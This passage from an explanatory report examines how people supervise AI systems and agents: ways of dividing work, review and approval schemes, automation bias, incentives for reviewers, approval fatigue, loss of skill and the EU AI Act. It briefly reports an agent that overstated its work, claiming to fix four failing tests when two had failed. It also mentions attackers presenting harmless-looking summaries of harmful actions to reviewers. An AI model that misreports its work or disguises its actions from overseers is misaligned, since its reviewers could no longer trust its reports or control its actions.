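Simple voting also ignores how sure each side is. *Human-AI Teams Make Better Decisions Than Superhuman Machines Alone*, from the Max Planck Institute for Neurobiology of Behavior, describes a method that weights judgements by confidence and can outperform either side alone, even where the AI is better. Shi and colleagues found no such gain from their automatic rules on AI safety questions. Pooling works only if confidence or past accuracy indicates who is right, and whether it does varies by task.

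A human–AI collective also needs answers that a computer can compare. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* suggests using the approach in law, disaster response and climate policy. Medicine has a standard list of diseases, but two legal strategies may share a goal and differ in timing, so someone would have to decide whether they count as the same answer.

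### Giving each the part it does better

A team can also split a case between people and AI, whereas deferral gives the whole case to one or the other. For example, an AI might search ten years of contracts for a clause, and a lawyer might then decide whether to enforce it.

*Are you a cyborg, a centaur, or a self-automator?* (Candelon, Kellogg and colleagues, 2026) studied 244 consultants who used GPT-4 to recommend a brand to a chief executive. About 60% worked with the AI on every part of the task, 27% handed over nearly all of it, and 14% used the AI only for parts they chose. The last group recommended the right brand most often. Some of those who worked with the AI throughout asked it to check its own answers, and accepted wrong ones because it justified them confidently.

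The consultants chose their own way of working, so the most accurate group may already have been better at the problem. With a stronger model, the consultants who handed everything to the AI might have done best. A division of work based on what people and AI each do better therefore needs regular review. It also has to save more effort than passing the work back and forth takes, as Demirer and colleagues point out.

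In programming, people usually do most of the planning and AI does most of the execution. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examined about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent. In a typical session, people made most of the decisions about what to do, and Claude made most of the decisions about how to do it. People who knew more about the subject got more work from Claude per instruction, so expertise can still be useful even when the AI does the execution.

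### Supervising an agent through a long project

Suppose an agent is moving a shop's 10,000 customer records to a new database. The shop can supervise it in at least five ways.

The owner can approve the plan before the agent starts. This takes little time and can reveal that the agent has misunderstood the goal. But the owner can't foresee every problem from the plan. For example, a step like "merge duplicate customers" may seem harmless, but the agent could merge the records of a father and son who share a name and address.

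The owner can also require approval only for risky actions, such as deleting the old database. This protects against irreversible mistakes if the owner can see what the action will affect. The owner can't tell from the delete command alone that 300 records never reached the new system. Some damage builds up through steps that look too minor to need approval. If those steps require approval too, the owner may tire and start approving everything.

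Reviews at checkpoints limit how much work an early mistake can waste. If the agent misreads the date format on the second day of a ten-day job, a final review would find the problem eight days later, while reviews every three days would find it the next day. Each review takes time, though, because the owner first has to work out what the agent has done since the last one.

Checking a sample of the finished records is a good way to find common errors. If 1% of the records are wrong, a random sample of 300 has about a 95% chance of including at least one. If only five records in the whole database are wrong, the chance falls to about 14%. Sampling can therefore estimate the general quality of the work, but it is likely to miss a rare error that could ruin one customer.

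Tests, formal verification and a second AI can check all of the work faster than any person could. For example, a program can compare all 10,000 old records with the new ones in seconds. But the program checks only what someone thought to specify, and a second AI may miss the same errors as the first.

The methods work best together. The shop could approve the plan, compare every record automatically, look closely at the merged customers and keep the old database until the new one has run for a month. The owner would then make a few important decisions and leave most of the work to the agent.

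### How closely people supervise agents

Experienced users of Claude Code seem to be moving from approving each action to watching the agent and interrupting it. Anthropic's study of agent autonomy found that new users used full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, but it completed the great majority of turns without interruption.

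People also allow this freedom in important work. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic's Claude Study Reveals Surprising Shift in How Humans Work With AI* (2026), independent research groups studied about 250,000 conversations with Claude and found that people delegated consequential tasks in more than half of them. None of these figures measures how many errors people caught. Experienced users may interrupt more because they notice more problems or because they give the agent harder work.

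### Asking for evidence along with the work

A reviewer can do little to check finished work that arrives with only a two-line message saying the problem is solved. One remedy is a delegation contract, a written brief that states the task, what the agent may change, what evidence it must return and how someone will judge the result.

Schmalbach (2026), in *Software Delegation Contracts*, tested such contracts on ten small programming tasks. Two Claude models of different strengths worked from either an ordinary request or a contract with the same information about the task. Across 64 runs, every piece of work passed a set of hidden checks, and no agent changed a file outside its task. The contracts therefore couldn't make the work more correct, but they greatly changed the reports:

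| | Ordinary request | Contract |
|---|---|---|
| Report lists changed files with reasons | 7% | 93% |
| Report lists the commands the agent ran | 7% | 70% |
| Report states known limitations | 0% | 80% |
| Reviewers' score for evidence (out of 5) | 3.9 | 4.7 |
| Average time per run | 33 seconds | 45 seconds |

No agent in these two groups described the remaining risks. Schmalbach required a section on them in four further runs, and the agents included one every time. Requiring this section takes little effort, so it makes sense to do so whenever the work carries more than a trivial risk.

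The reviewers were AI models from the same family as the agents, so the scores may not reflect what a person would find useful. The bigger limitation is that none of the work was wrong, so the study shows that contracts produce reports with more evidence, but not that this evidence helps reviewers find errors. A detailed report can also contain errors. One agent that had received an ordinary request reported fixing four failing tests when only two had been failing, and one of the three reviewers missed the error.

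### Moving Bun to Rust in 11 days

Bun is a tool that runs programs written in JavaScript and TypeScript. In 2026 its creator, Jarred Sumner, used Claude to rewrite it from the programming language Zig into Rust, which makes some memory errors easier to prevent. According to a Russian news report, *Bun завершил перенос с Zig на Rust* (2026), the job covered 535,496 lines of Zig and took 11 days, with up to 64 copies of Claude working at once. Sumner estimated that the rewrite would have taken three developers about a year by hand, and that the AI use would have cost about $165,000 at standard prices.

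The Bun rewrite added more than one million lines of code, too many for one engineer to read, so one agent wrote code, two others looked for errors and a fourth applied the fixes. Before the new version replaced the old one in the main codebase, it had to pass all of Bun's existing tests on six platforms, and nobody removed or skipped any tests. The team later ran 11 rounds of security checks and began continuously feeding unusual inputs to the parts of the program that read code.

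A rewrite suits this division unusually well because the old program already defined what the new one should do, and people had written many of the checks before the agents started. A new product has no old version to compare with, so someone has to decide what counts as correct behaviour.

Even these tests didn't cover everything. The team found 19 regressions, things that worked in the old version but broke in the new one, and reported fixing them all. About 4% of the new code is also in sections where Rust's usual memory protections don't fully apply.

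Piirainen, in *Bun 1.4 Rust rewrite is not looking good*, criticises how the project went after the rewrite. Sumner had announced the first stable release for 7 July, but it still wasn't out by 17 August. More than 5,000 proposed changes were waiting, and in one month a bot made 15,800 changes while Sumner made 790. This doesn't prove that the rewrite caused the delay, and Claude Code was already using the new version. But it fits the pattern in which agents produce code faster than people can decide what to release.

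Sumner is also not a neutral judge of the result. He discloses in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Bun, 2026) that Anthropic bought Bun in December 2025, that he works there, and that he used an unreleased version of Claude Fable 5 for much of the rewrite.

### Proofs for 123 software libraries

Tests check a program on selected inputs, while a formal proof can cover every input within stated limits. A function that reads a 32-bit number has about 4.3 billion possible inputs, so a thousand tests would cover fewer than one in four million of them.

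Such proofs used to take too much work for most software. People spent about 20 work-years verifying seL4, the core of an operating system. In October 2026, Anthropic and its partner Theorem announced that Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries (collections of reusable code). Anthropic describes the project in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale*.

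As with the mathematical proofs, people mainly have to check that the proven statement, including its limits, is the one they need. For example, the proof for a RISC-V chip library shows that certain test programs built from it can't crash with a memory error. It covers only programs that do one thing at a time and inputs up to a set size. A larger input could still cause a crash, and a program that never crashes can still calculate the wrong answer.

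In some cases Claude found a bug and changed the code before proving it secure. Someone then has to check that the change kept everything users rely on, because a library that rejected every input would be secure but unusable.

### How much AI research Claude leads

Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development work in August 2026, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*).

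The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own Claude models, which can assess far more work than people could read but may share a mistaken idea of what leading a project involves. Any such share also depends on the unit used, such as tasks or hours. If Claude led 26 one-hour tasks and people led 74 ten-hour tasks, Claude would have led 26% of the tasks but only about 3% of the hours. The rapid rise is probably more informative than the exact level, if Anthropic used the same method throughout.

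Some evidence suggests that AI is also taking over parts of the planning. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports an internal Anthropic test of whether Claude could choose a better next step than a human researcher at difficult points in real research sessions. Claude's score rose from 51% in November 2025 to 64% in April 2026. Results from difficult points may not apply to ordinary decisions, but they weaken the assumption that people will always plan better.

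"Under human supervision" could describe anything from close direction to a quick look at the results. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) propose measuring the "oversight gap", the difference between how much oversight the work needs and how much it gets. Automation can widen the gap by producing more work to check and leaving researchers less familiar with the details. It can also narrow the gap by freeing researchers' time and providing better checking tools.

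Chan and colleagues recommend tracking how researchers spend their time, how often AI makes high-stakes decisions and how many of its errors get past review. A company should worry if the last two rise together. According to TokenFeed, an anonymous news summary, Anthropic has calculated that an automated Claude reviewer would have caught about a third of the problems that got past its human reviewers. This supports adding an AI reviewer to the human ones but doesn't show that it could replace them, because the figure leaves out the problems that people caught and the AI would have missed.

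### Which division suits which task

These are starting points, and an organisation should test them on its own work. Most projects include several of these types of task.

| Type of task | Suitable division | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Many similar judgements that the AI makes better than people, with cheap errors | The AI decides and people audit a sample | A small sample misses rare errors |
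| Yes-or-no judgements that people and AI make about equally well | Both judge separately and a second person settles disagreements | The people and the AI share the same errors |
| Open-ended questions with comparable answers, such as diagnoses | Pool ranked lists from several people and AI models | The rule outvotes a lone expert who is right |
| Judgements that depend on information only the person has | The person decides with AI advice, or gives the AI the missing information | The person ignores good advice or counts shared evidence twice |
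| Rewriting software that already has thorough tests | Agents do the work, tests check it, and an engineer designs the process and handles failures | The tests don't cover something users rely on |
| Showing that software has a precise security property | AI writes the proof, a proof checker confirms it, and experts check the statement | The statement is wrong or too narrow |
| New products, research and strategy | People choose the goal, approve the plan and review at checkpoints | Reviewers lose track of the details between checkpoints |
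| Irreversible actions within a longer project | The agent prepares the action and a person approves it | The request doesn't show the consequences |
| Choices between competing values | AI sets out the options and people choose | The AI leaves out an option that people would have preferred |

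## Why reviewers miss errors and what helps

Reviewers may miss errors because they defer to the AI, gain too little from checking carefully, find the work tiring or dull, or have lost the skill. An organisation needs to know which of these is happening, because a bonus won't help a radiologist who has forgotten how to read a scan without AI. Training might, but not if the radiologist has only forty seconds per scan.

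### Deferring to the machine

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. Researchers first described it in aviation and later found it in medicine. Sánchez considers an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues the clearest estimate of how large the bias is. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the product, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

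| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced radiologists got more than half of the misleading cases wrong. The exact figures may not apply in a hospital, because the AI was simulated and was wrong far more often than a good product would be.

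*Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026) tested whether doctors would notice an AI system breaking down while they used it. The 48 participants classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. The paper calls them physicians, although 18 were final-year medical students. All participants read that the AI had been 96% accurate in earlier tests, but the researchers had edited its answers so that its accuracy was 90% on the first ten recordings and 60%, 50% and 0% on the next three sets of ten.

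The participants' average accuracy fell from 81% in the first block of ten to 58% in the last. Half of them classified each sound before seeing the AI's answer, and the accuracy of these first answers did not fall significantly, so the sounds don't seem to have become harder. From the second block on, participants did better than the failing AI but worse than people working without it.

Asking people to judge first, a common remedy, didn't improve accuracy here. The rationale is that someone who has already formed an opinion should find it easier to reject a bad suggestion. In the last block, participants who judged first scored 52%, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first. With only 24 people in each group, this is weak evidence that judging first does harm. Those who judged first still often formed a correct opinion and then gave it up. Their confidence in their own answers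 fell sooner than their trust in the AI. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the advertised 96% accuracy led participants to doubt themselves instead of the AI.

Only six of the 48 people mentioned without prompting that the AI had become less reliable, and only 18 reported it when asked directly about changes. Anyone who had worked out what was happening in the last block could have scored 100% on it by always choosing the opposite of the AI's answer.

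Every participant in the experiment went through the blocks in the same order, and in the last block the picture of each heart sound came from a different recording, so the researchers can't separate the effect of the wrong answers from the effect of the mismatch. The experiment also differs from a clinic, where doctors would have other information about the patient but less time.

A first judgement may be more useful if the same person can't overwrite it. Berger and colleagues tested a two-person rule that prevents this by sending disagreements to someone who hasn't seen the AI's answer. Schlicker and colleagues also want hospitals and developers to share the job of detecting malfunctions, because hospitals and developers can pool results from many doctors. Ten cases are too few for one doctor to tell whether the AI's error rate has risen from 10% to 20%, but a hospital can easily tell from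 a thousand confirmed diagnoses.

The diagnoses have to be confirmed, because a hospital that tracked only how often the AI called a heart sound abnormal would have noticed nothing wrong in the last block of the experiment. The AI was wrong about all ten sounds in that block, but it called five normal and five abnormal, as a perfect system would have.

### How much the "AI" label matters

People also defer to other people, so a reviewer who accepts a wrong answer from an AI might have accepted it from a colleague. *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) tested this with 1,339 teachers in Greece. Each teacher saw a student's exercise with a score of 5 out of 10, randomly attributed to either a colleague or an AI system. The work deserved 8 in one version and 2 in the other. A list showed which of the five answers were correct, so a teacher could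 find the right score by counting.

The table shows how far, on average, the teachers' own scores were from the correct score. A teacher who left the 5 unchanged would be 3 points off.

| Suggested score | Attributed to a colleague | Attributed to an AI |
|---|---|---|
| Too harsh (the work deserved 8) | 1.38 | 1.58 |
| Too lenient (the work deserved 2) | 1.93 | 1.81 |

Teachers corrected overly harsh scores less when they thought an AI had given them. The paper reports a 22% larger gap after adjusting for differences between the teachers, while the simple averages differ by 14%. When scores were too lenient, believing they came from an AI made no clear difference.

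Under both labels, teachers who could have found the right score by counting were still 1.4 to 1.9 points off on average, which is more striking than the difference between the labels. Many probably stayed close to the 5 because it was the score they were shown, whoever had supplied it. The experiment can't show how many, because no group graded the same exercise without a suggested score.

Goulas and colleagues think teachers accepted harsh AI scores because they saw the AI as competent. Their own data make this doubtful, because teachers rated the AI's ability below the colleague's in both versions. The effect was clearest among teachers who were under 51, had postgraduate degrees or felt confident with technology. The differences between groups are uncertain, but they don't support the idea that people who are enthusiastic about technology make better reviewers.

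A program that added up the marks would have caught every one of these errors, so no reviewer should have to look for them.

### When careful checking doesn't pay

A reviewer who skims may be making a reasonable choice. In an online fact-checking experiment in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026), people put in less effort when they saw a confident AI prediction. If confident predictions are nearly always right, most of the effort saved would not have caught an error, but the organisation still wants someone to find the few predictions that are wrong.

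Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School find that it costs more to keep reviewers vigilant as the AI gets more reliable. They call this problem the human-AI contracting paradox, and the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* summarises the finding.

Suppose an employer can't observe effort and pays a bonus only when the final output is correct. A reviewer who approves everything gets the bonus whenever the AI is right. Careful checking earns an additional bonus only when the AI is wrong and the reviewer catches the error. Checking is therefore worth the reviewer's effort only if:

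bonus ≥ cost of effort ÷ (AI error rate × chance of catching an error)

Suppose a reviewer receives a bonus whenever the final answer is correct. If the reviewer would want $2 for the effort of checking a case carefully, and catches 80% of errors by doing so, the bonus must be at least $25 when the AI is wrong 10% of the time and at least $250 when it is wrong 1% of the time. The employer would pay this bonus on almost every case, including all those where the AI was already right.

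As a result, employers may give up on checks that are worth having. At an error rate of 1%, careful checking prevents 0.8 errors per hundred cases. The reviewer's effort costs $2 a case, so checking is worthwhile if an error would cost more than $250. But an employer who has to pay the $250 bonus does better to skip the review unless an error would cost more than about $31,000. According to the Wharton summary, managers might also delay adopting better AI, or prefer a less reliable system because it keeps people engaged.

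The paradox depends on the employer not being able to fine reviewers. In the 1% example, the employer could pay $2.50 a case and charge $250 for every wrong output the reviewer missed. On average, a careful reviewer would lose 50 cents a case in fines and keep $2, while a careless one would keep nothing. This would cost the employer far less than the bonus, but few people would accept a job in which one missed error cancels the pay for a hundred cases. Doctors and auditors already face something like a fine because they can lose a licence or a reputation. The paradox should therefore be weaker for them than for anonymous workers paid by the task, though the Wharton summary warns that professional norms alone won't sustain attention when the AI rarely fails.

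*Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) proves that more elaborate bonuses don't solve the problem if they depend only on accuracy. When pay rises in proportion to the number of correct outputs, a tenfold fall in the error rate raises the minimum cost about tenfold. More flexible schemes, such as a bonus for reaching an accuracy target, might cost less, but their minimum cost still grows without limit as errors become rarer. Spot checks on ordinary cases don't help either, because the AI is right in nearly all of those too.

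Yin and colleagues propose planting errors and paying reviewers for catching them. If the employer plants an error in 5% of cases, the same reviewer needs a bonus of $50 for each one caught:

$2 ÷ (0.05 × 0.8) = $50

A careful reviewer catches a planted error in 4% of cases, so the bonuses cost the employer an average of $2 a case. That cost stays the same however accurate the AI becomes. Reviewers would also come across errors more often, which may help them stay alert.

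The method works only if reviewers can't tell planted errors from real ones. Yin and colleagues suggest altering correct AI outputs or reusing past mistakes that have already been corrected. Past mistakes are more realistic, but an organisation may have few of them. The organisation also has to remove each planted error before anyone acts on it. In the researchers' experiments, combining planted errors with careful selection of cases gave more accurate results for the money than either did alone. Their proof assumes that reviewers know how often errors are planted and maximise their own benefit, which real employees may not do.

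In *When Thinking Pays Off*, Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2026) instead varied the bonus from case to case. They note that accepting the AI's answer takes no effort. If a correct answer earns 6 pence, a wrong one costs nothing and the effort of solving the problem is worth 1 penny, a rational person accepts the AI's answer unless their own chance of being right is at least 17 percentage points higher than the AI's. People can therefore rely on the AI too much even when they know exactly how accurate it is.

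The researchers asked 180 people to identify distorted images with help from an AI and a display of its confidence. They divided the participants into three groups with the same maximum pay.

| Group | Pay for a correct answer | Bonus for solving the image without accepting the AI's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 6p | None |
| Flat bonus | 3p | 3p for any image solved correctly |
| Varying bonus | 3p | 6p, but only where the AI had low confidence |

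The varying bonus reduced overreliance and improved accuracy. The flat bonus led people to make worse decisions in pursuit of the extra money, because it also rewarded them for working alone on images that the AI handled better.

A varying bonus doesn't encourage people to check answers that are confident but wrong. Planted errors can, so an organisation could sensibly use both. The bonus also requires confidence figures that reliably show where the AI is weak. If all the errors made by the AI with the 1% error rate fell within a recognisable tenth of cases, its error rate there would be 10%, and the accuracy bonus on those cases could fall from $250 to $25.

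Most employees have targets rather than a bonus for each case. A claims reviewer whose manager counts only the files cleared each day has a reason to approve them quickly. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* recommends removing such targets and giving the review to someone who doesn't benefit from approval. Both changes cost less than a bonus scheme and are probably a better place to start.

### Too many requests and too little interest

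AI agents can ask for permission so often that people stop reading the requests, a problem known as approval fatigue. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Margaret Mitchell, Avijit Ghosh and Samir Passi describe the shortcuts people take to keep up. Experienced programmers may treat an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it will do, or assume code is correct because it passes its tests.

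According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), Anthropic and Perplexity both told the US government that approval fatigue is a core vulnerability. Microsoft argued that agents should send people only the actions that are uncertain or have a large impact. The document also cites work in which Google DeepMind anticipates attackers wearing reviewers down or showing them harmless-looking summaries of harmful actions.

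Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argue that tired reviewers could also make the AI worse. Developers often train AI systems on signals of what users approve. If a tired reviewer approves any output that is fluent and easy to skim, training could reward the AI for producing more of it, and the next version's output would be harder to check. The mechanism is plausible, but they present it as a risk and don't measure it.

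The most direct remedy is to send reviewers fewer requests. A reviewer who handles 400 requests in an eight-hour day has 72 seconds for each. If automatic checks and clear limits on the agent's authority settle nine-tenths of them, the reviewer has 12 minutes for each of the rest. Grouping related actions can also help, because ten small payments to the same account may look suspicious together even if each looks harmless alone.

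The paper also suggests compulsory breaks, moving people between tasks, and sharing long jobs among several reviewers. It draws these ideas from research on other kinds of work and doesn't test them on people who supervise agents. It acknowledges that the prompts it suggests to make reviewers stop and think have another drawback, because people may dislike systems designed to reduce overreliance.

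Oversight can be tedious even with a lighter workload. Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026), in *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, followed eight university tutors for three months while they supervised an AI assistant that helped 159 students with statistics. The tutors had to review at least five conversations a week and comment on the assistant's behaviour. They considered the workload manageable but found the work repetitive and often pointless, and one called it "time-consuming for the wrong reasons".

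The tutors' main complaint was that they couldn't see whether their comments changed anything. For most of the study the comments changed nothing, because the lecturer wanted to assess their quality before using them. The tutors also weren't sure what to look for. One realised that he or she had treated the same behaviour as a problem in one conversation and as the opposite in another.

In week nine the researchers changed the interface and used the tutors' comments to revise the assistant's instructions. Tutors could now choose which conversations to review, save some for later, discuss them with each other, get feedback on their comments and send messages to students. They liked choosing, and sharing odd conversations gave them a sense of community. All but one said they felt more capable at the task. But the tutors still doubted that their work mattered, and Faas and colleagues conclude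 that no interface can fix this if reviewers' corrections don't visibly affect the system.

With only eight tutors, the study can't show how common these feelings are. It also didn't measure how many of the assistant's errors the tutors missed, so the link between dull work and poor checking is an inference. Still, two of the remedies take little effort. An organisation can give reviewers written examples of what counts as an error and tell them what happened after they reported one.

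### Losing the skill to check

People who let an AI do the work get less practice at it, which is one of Bainbridge's ironies of automation. Thinking skills, which a reviewer depends on almost entirely, may fade sooner than manual skills. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) cites a 2014 study by Casner and colleagues, which found that airline pilots who relied on automation kept their ability to handle the controls better than the thinking skills that manual flying requires.

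The best-known evidence about AI comes from a 2025 colonoscopy study by Budzyń and colleagues. *The enrichment paradox* (2026) reports that after doctors had used AI for 12 weeks, their rate of finding adenomas without it was 21% lower than before. This is a relative fall, so a doctor who used to find adenomas in 28 of every 100 patients would now find them in about 22.

The study was observational, so it can't establish that AI caused the fall. The patients examined without AI may have differed before and after its introduction, or the doctors may have become busier. Twelve weeks is also a short time for experienced specialists to lose a skill. They may instead have got used to the AI's prompts and looked less carefully without them, in which case they might recover quickly. A trial that randomly assigned some doctors to keep working without AI would provide much stronger evidence.

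Even if the fall is real, using the AI could be worthwhile. In the colonoscopy trial that Sánchez describes, doctors found adenomas in 54.8% of patients when they used AI and 40.4% when they didn't. If relying on AI reduced the rate without it by 21%, to about 32%, a hospital would still find more adenomas overall as long as the AI was available for more than about 37% of procedures. This is a rough illustration, because it combines two studies and assumes that doctors' results with AI don't also decline.

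*The Institutional Window* (2026) uses a simple model to estimate how much work people must keep doing to maintain their skill. In the model, people learn when they are working on a case and the AI fails, and they lose skill when they leave cases to the AI. Their skill holds steady if the gain is at least as large as the loss:

φ × π × h ≥ γ × (1 − h)

Here *h* is the share of cases people work on, π is the AI's failure rate, φ is how much people learn from each failure, and γ is the rate at which they lose skill. Solving for *h* gives the minimum share:

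h = γ ÷ (φπ + γ)

With γ = 0.05 and φ = 1, people must work on 33% of cases when the AI fails 10% of the time, but 83% when it fails 1% of the time. When the AI is better, people have fewer failures to learn from but forget at the same rate. *Managing the Human Fallback* (2026) reaches the same conclusion. *The Institutional Window* applies the formula to real occupations and finds a minimum share of 75% for software development and auditing, 81% for social work and 92% for radiology.

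Taken literally, this result means that a radiology department would have to give up nearly all the time that AI saves. But it depends heavily on the assumption that people learn only from the AI's failures. A radiologist who reads a scan unaided and then finds out the diagnosis can learn from the case whether or not the AI was right. *The Institutional Window* includes a version of the model in which people also learn from checking correct outputs. The last column below assumes that they learn a tenth as much from a correct output as from a failure.

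| AI failure rate | Minimum share if people learn only from failures | Minimum share if they also learn from correct outputs |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 33% | 21% |
| 1% | 83% | 31% |
| 0.1% | 98% | 33% |

Even this small amount of learning keeps the minimum share from rising much above a third. What people do with each case therefore matters as much as how many cases they get. Someone who clicks "approve" on a correct output probably learns nothing, which moves the figures back towards the middle column.

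*The enrichment paradox* uses a different model, in which people learn from practice itself, and concludes that doing 20% of tasks without AI would preserve most of their ability. The gap between 20% and 92% shows how little anyone knows about the right amount of practice. *Managing the Human Fallback* also assumes that people already as good as the AI lose no skill, so its model is a poor guide to what happens to the best experts.

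An organisation doesn't have to keep everybody's skills at their current level. It could have a few people do much of their work without AI and rely on them for difficult reviews and breakdowns, or rotate staff through periods of unaided work. Either way, it should occasionally test staff on unaided cases, because their AI-assisted results don't show whether they could manage alone. European law requires the people who oversee high-risk AI to be competent but, as *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* points out, the law doesn't specify how they should stay competent.

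Judging a case before seeing the AI's answer may be more useful for keeping skills than for catching errors. Melbye, Rudebeck and Pasterkamp (2026), in *Chest auscultation*, suggest that doctors listen to a patient's chest themselves and then compare what they heard with the AI's interpretation. Schlicker and colleagues also think that independent judgements might preserve diagnostic skill, although such judgements didn't improve accuracy in the heart-sound experiment. Neither paper tests this over time. Doctors will learn most from the comparison if they also find out which interpretation was correct.

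### Signs that review has become a formality

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* warns that review can become a reflex long before a serious error gets through, so a clean record is little reassurance. Changes in how people review are more informative than a single low override rate. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* proposes tracking several such changes, including the first four in this table. Each change can have a harmless explanation, so it needs a follow-up check.

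| Warning sign | Harmless explanation | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews get quicker but the approval rate stays the same | Reviewers have become more efficient | Compare how many planted errors they catch now and earlier |
| Complex cases take no longer than simple ones | Complex cases come with better evidence | Ask a reviewer to explain a recent complex approval |
| Reviewers disagree with the AI less and less | The AI has improved | Have someone judge a sample again without seeing the AI's answer |
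| Reviewers don't ask for more information when the stakes are high | The request already includes it | See whether they opened the supporting documents |
| Reviewers can't name an error they caught recently | There were none to catch | Look for errors that someone found later |

Collecting these figures is a form of workplace surveillance, and managers may be tempted to use them to rank staff. Reviewers can also learn to meet a target without doing the work. If a company sets a minimum review time, for example, a reviewer can leave a file open while doing something else.

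Planted errors are harder to game if reviewers can't recognise them, and a company doesn't need many to detect a large decline. A reviewer who normally catches 80% of them has only about a one in 400 chance of catching ten or fewer out of twenty through bad luck. A score that low is a good reason to give the reviewer a break, different work or more training, and to recheck what they approved recently.

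## Who answers when the work goes wrong

Suppose a hospital's AI tool misses a small bleed on a brain scan, and the radiologist who reviews the scan misses it too. The radiologist signed the report, but others contributed to the mistake. A manager had allowed one minute per scan, the hospital had never tested the tool on its own patients, and the developer knew the tool was weak on small bleeds but mentioned this only deep in the manual. Reviewers miss errors even in good conditions. If the hospital asks only who approved the report, everyone else can repeat their part of the mistake.

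### What each party can see and change

| Party | Can see | Can change | Should answer for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Test results, and faults reported by all its customers | The model, the interface and the instructions | Defects, and weaknesses it didn't disclose |
| Organisation using the system | Its own cases and how they turned out | Whether, where and for how long it uses the system | Choosing a suitable system and checking that it still works |
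| Manager | Queues, staffing and review times | Caseloads and targets | Giving reviewers enough time and support |
| Reviewer | The case on the screen | Whether to accept, change or reject the output | Careful judgement with the time and information available |
| Regulator | Incidents across many organisations | The rules, and whether a system stays in use | Acting on patterns that no single organisation could notice |

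A duty should go to someone who can find out that something is wrong and do something about it, because only then can it prevent harm. If a radiologist notices that an AI tool fails on images from a new scanner but can't switch the tool off, the hospital should either let radiologists switch it off or name someone who must decide the same day whether to do so.

Responsibility must depend on what a party could reasonably have found out, as well as what it knew. Otherwise a hospital could escape responsibility by never measuring its error rate. Paying compensation is separate from being at fault. An injured patient needs the money even if nobody was careless, so the law can make the hospital or the developer pay without deciding whose conduct has to change.

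Responsibility for a decision can be hard to see in individual cases. Say the tool misses 100 bleeds a year, and radiologists catch 80 of them when they have five minutes per scan but only 40 when they have one. A manager who cuts the time from five minutes to one causes 40 more missed bleeds a year, but only the radiologists' signatures are on those reports.

### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act divides the duties for high-risk systems between the developer, which it calls the provider, and the organisation using the system, which it calls the deployer. In the version on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people who do this must be able to:

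- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- ignore, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system at all
- stop the system safely.

For systems that identify people remotely, for example from their faces, an extra rule requires at least two competent people to separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it. EU or national law can waive this rule as disproportionate for police, migration, border and asylum work, where a false match can do a lot of damage.

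The European Commission's *Article 26* page lists the duties of deployers. They must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must also monitor the AI system, keep its logs for at least six months and report serious incidents. If they have reason to think using the system as instructed may put health, safety or fundamental rights at risk, they must suspend its use and inform the provider and the authorities.

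Both articles put the duties on organisations and give the reviewer abilities. Neither requires the reviewer to catch a particular share of errors, although an employer or a professional body may still discipline a reviewer who misses an error. This arrangement better fits the principle that duty should follow power than a rule telling reviewers to be careful would.

Workload is the weak point, because neither article limits how many cases a reviewer may handle or specifies how long a review should take. "Necessary support" could cover this, but Article 26 also preserves the deployer's freedom to organise its own resources. The Act addresses automation bias mainly through what the provider builds or recommends, while the deployer sets the caseloads and targets that can make the bias worse. An on-screen warning might make reviewers aware of the bias without helping them resist it.

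Melanie Fink groups the requirements of Article 14 under the overseer's authority, comprehension and environment. A regulator's questions about workload would fit naturally under environment. Leiden University (2026) reports that she cautions against assuming that a human in the loop automatically makes decisions safer or fairer.

These duties don't apply yet. The European Union postponed them because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) sets the start date at 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as hiring and credit scoring, and at 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices.

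Systems already on the market by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. These protections therefore might not cover a scan-reading tool that was first sold in 2027 and is still in use at a private clinic, although medical device law would still apply.

### Decisions with no human involved

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), reproduced in GDPR.eu's *Art. 22 GDPR*, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects. Decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on explicit consent are exempt. Even these decisions require safeguards, which may include the right to human intervention, according to the Irish Data Protection Commission's *Your rights in relation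 to automated decision making, including profiling*.

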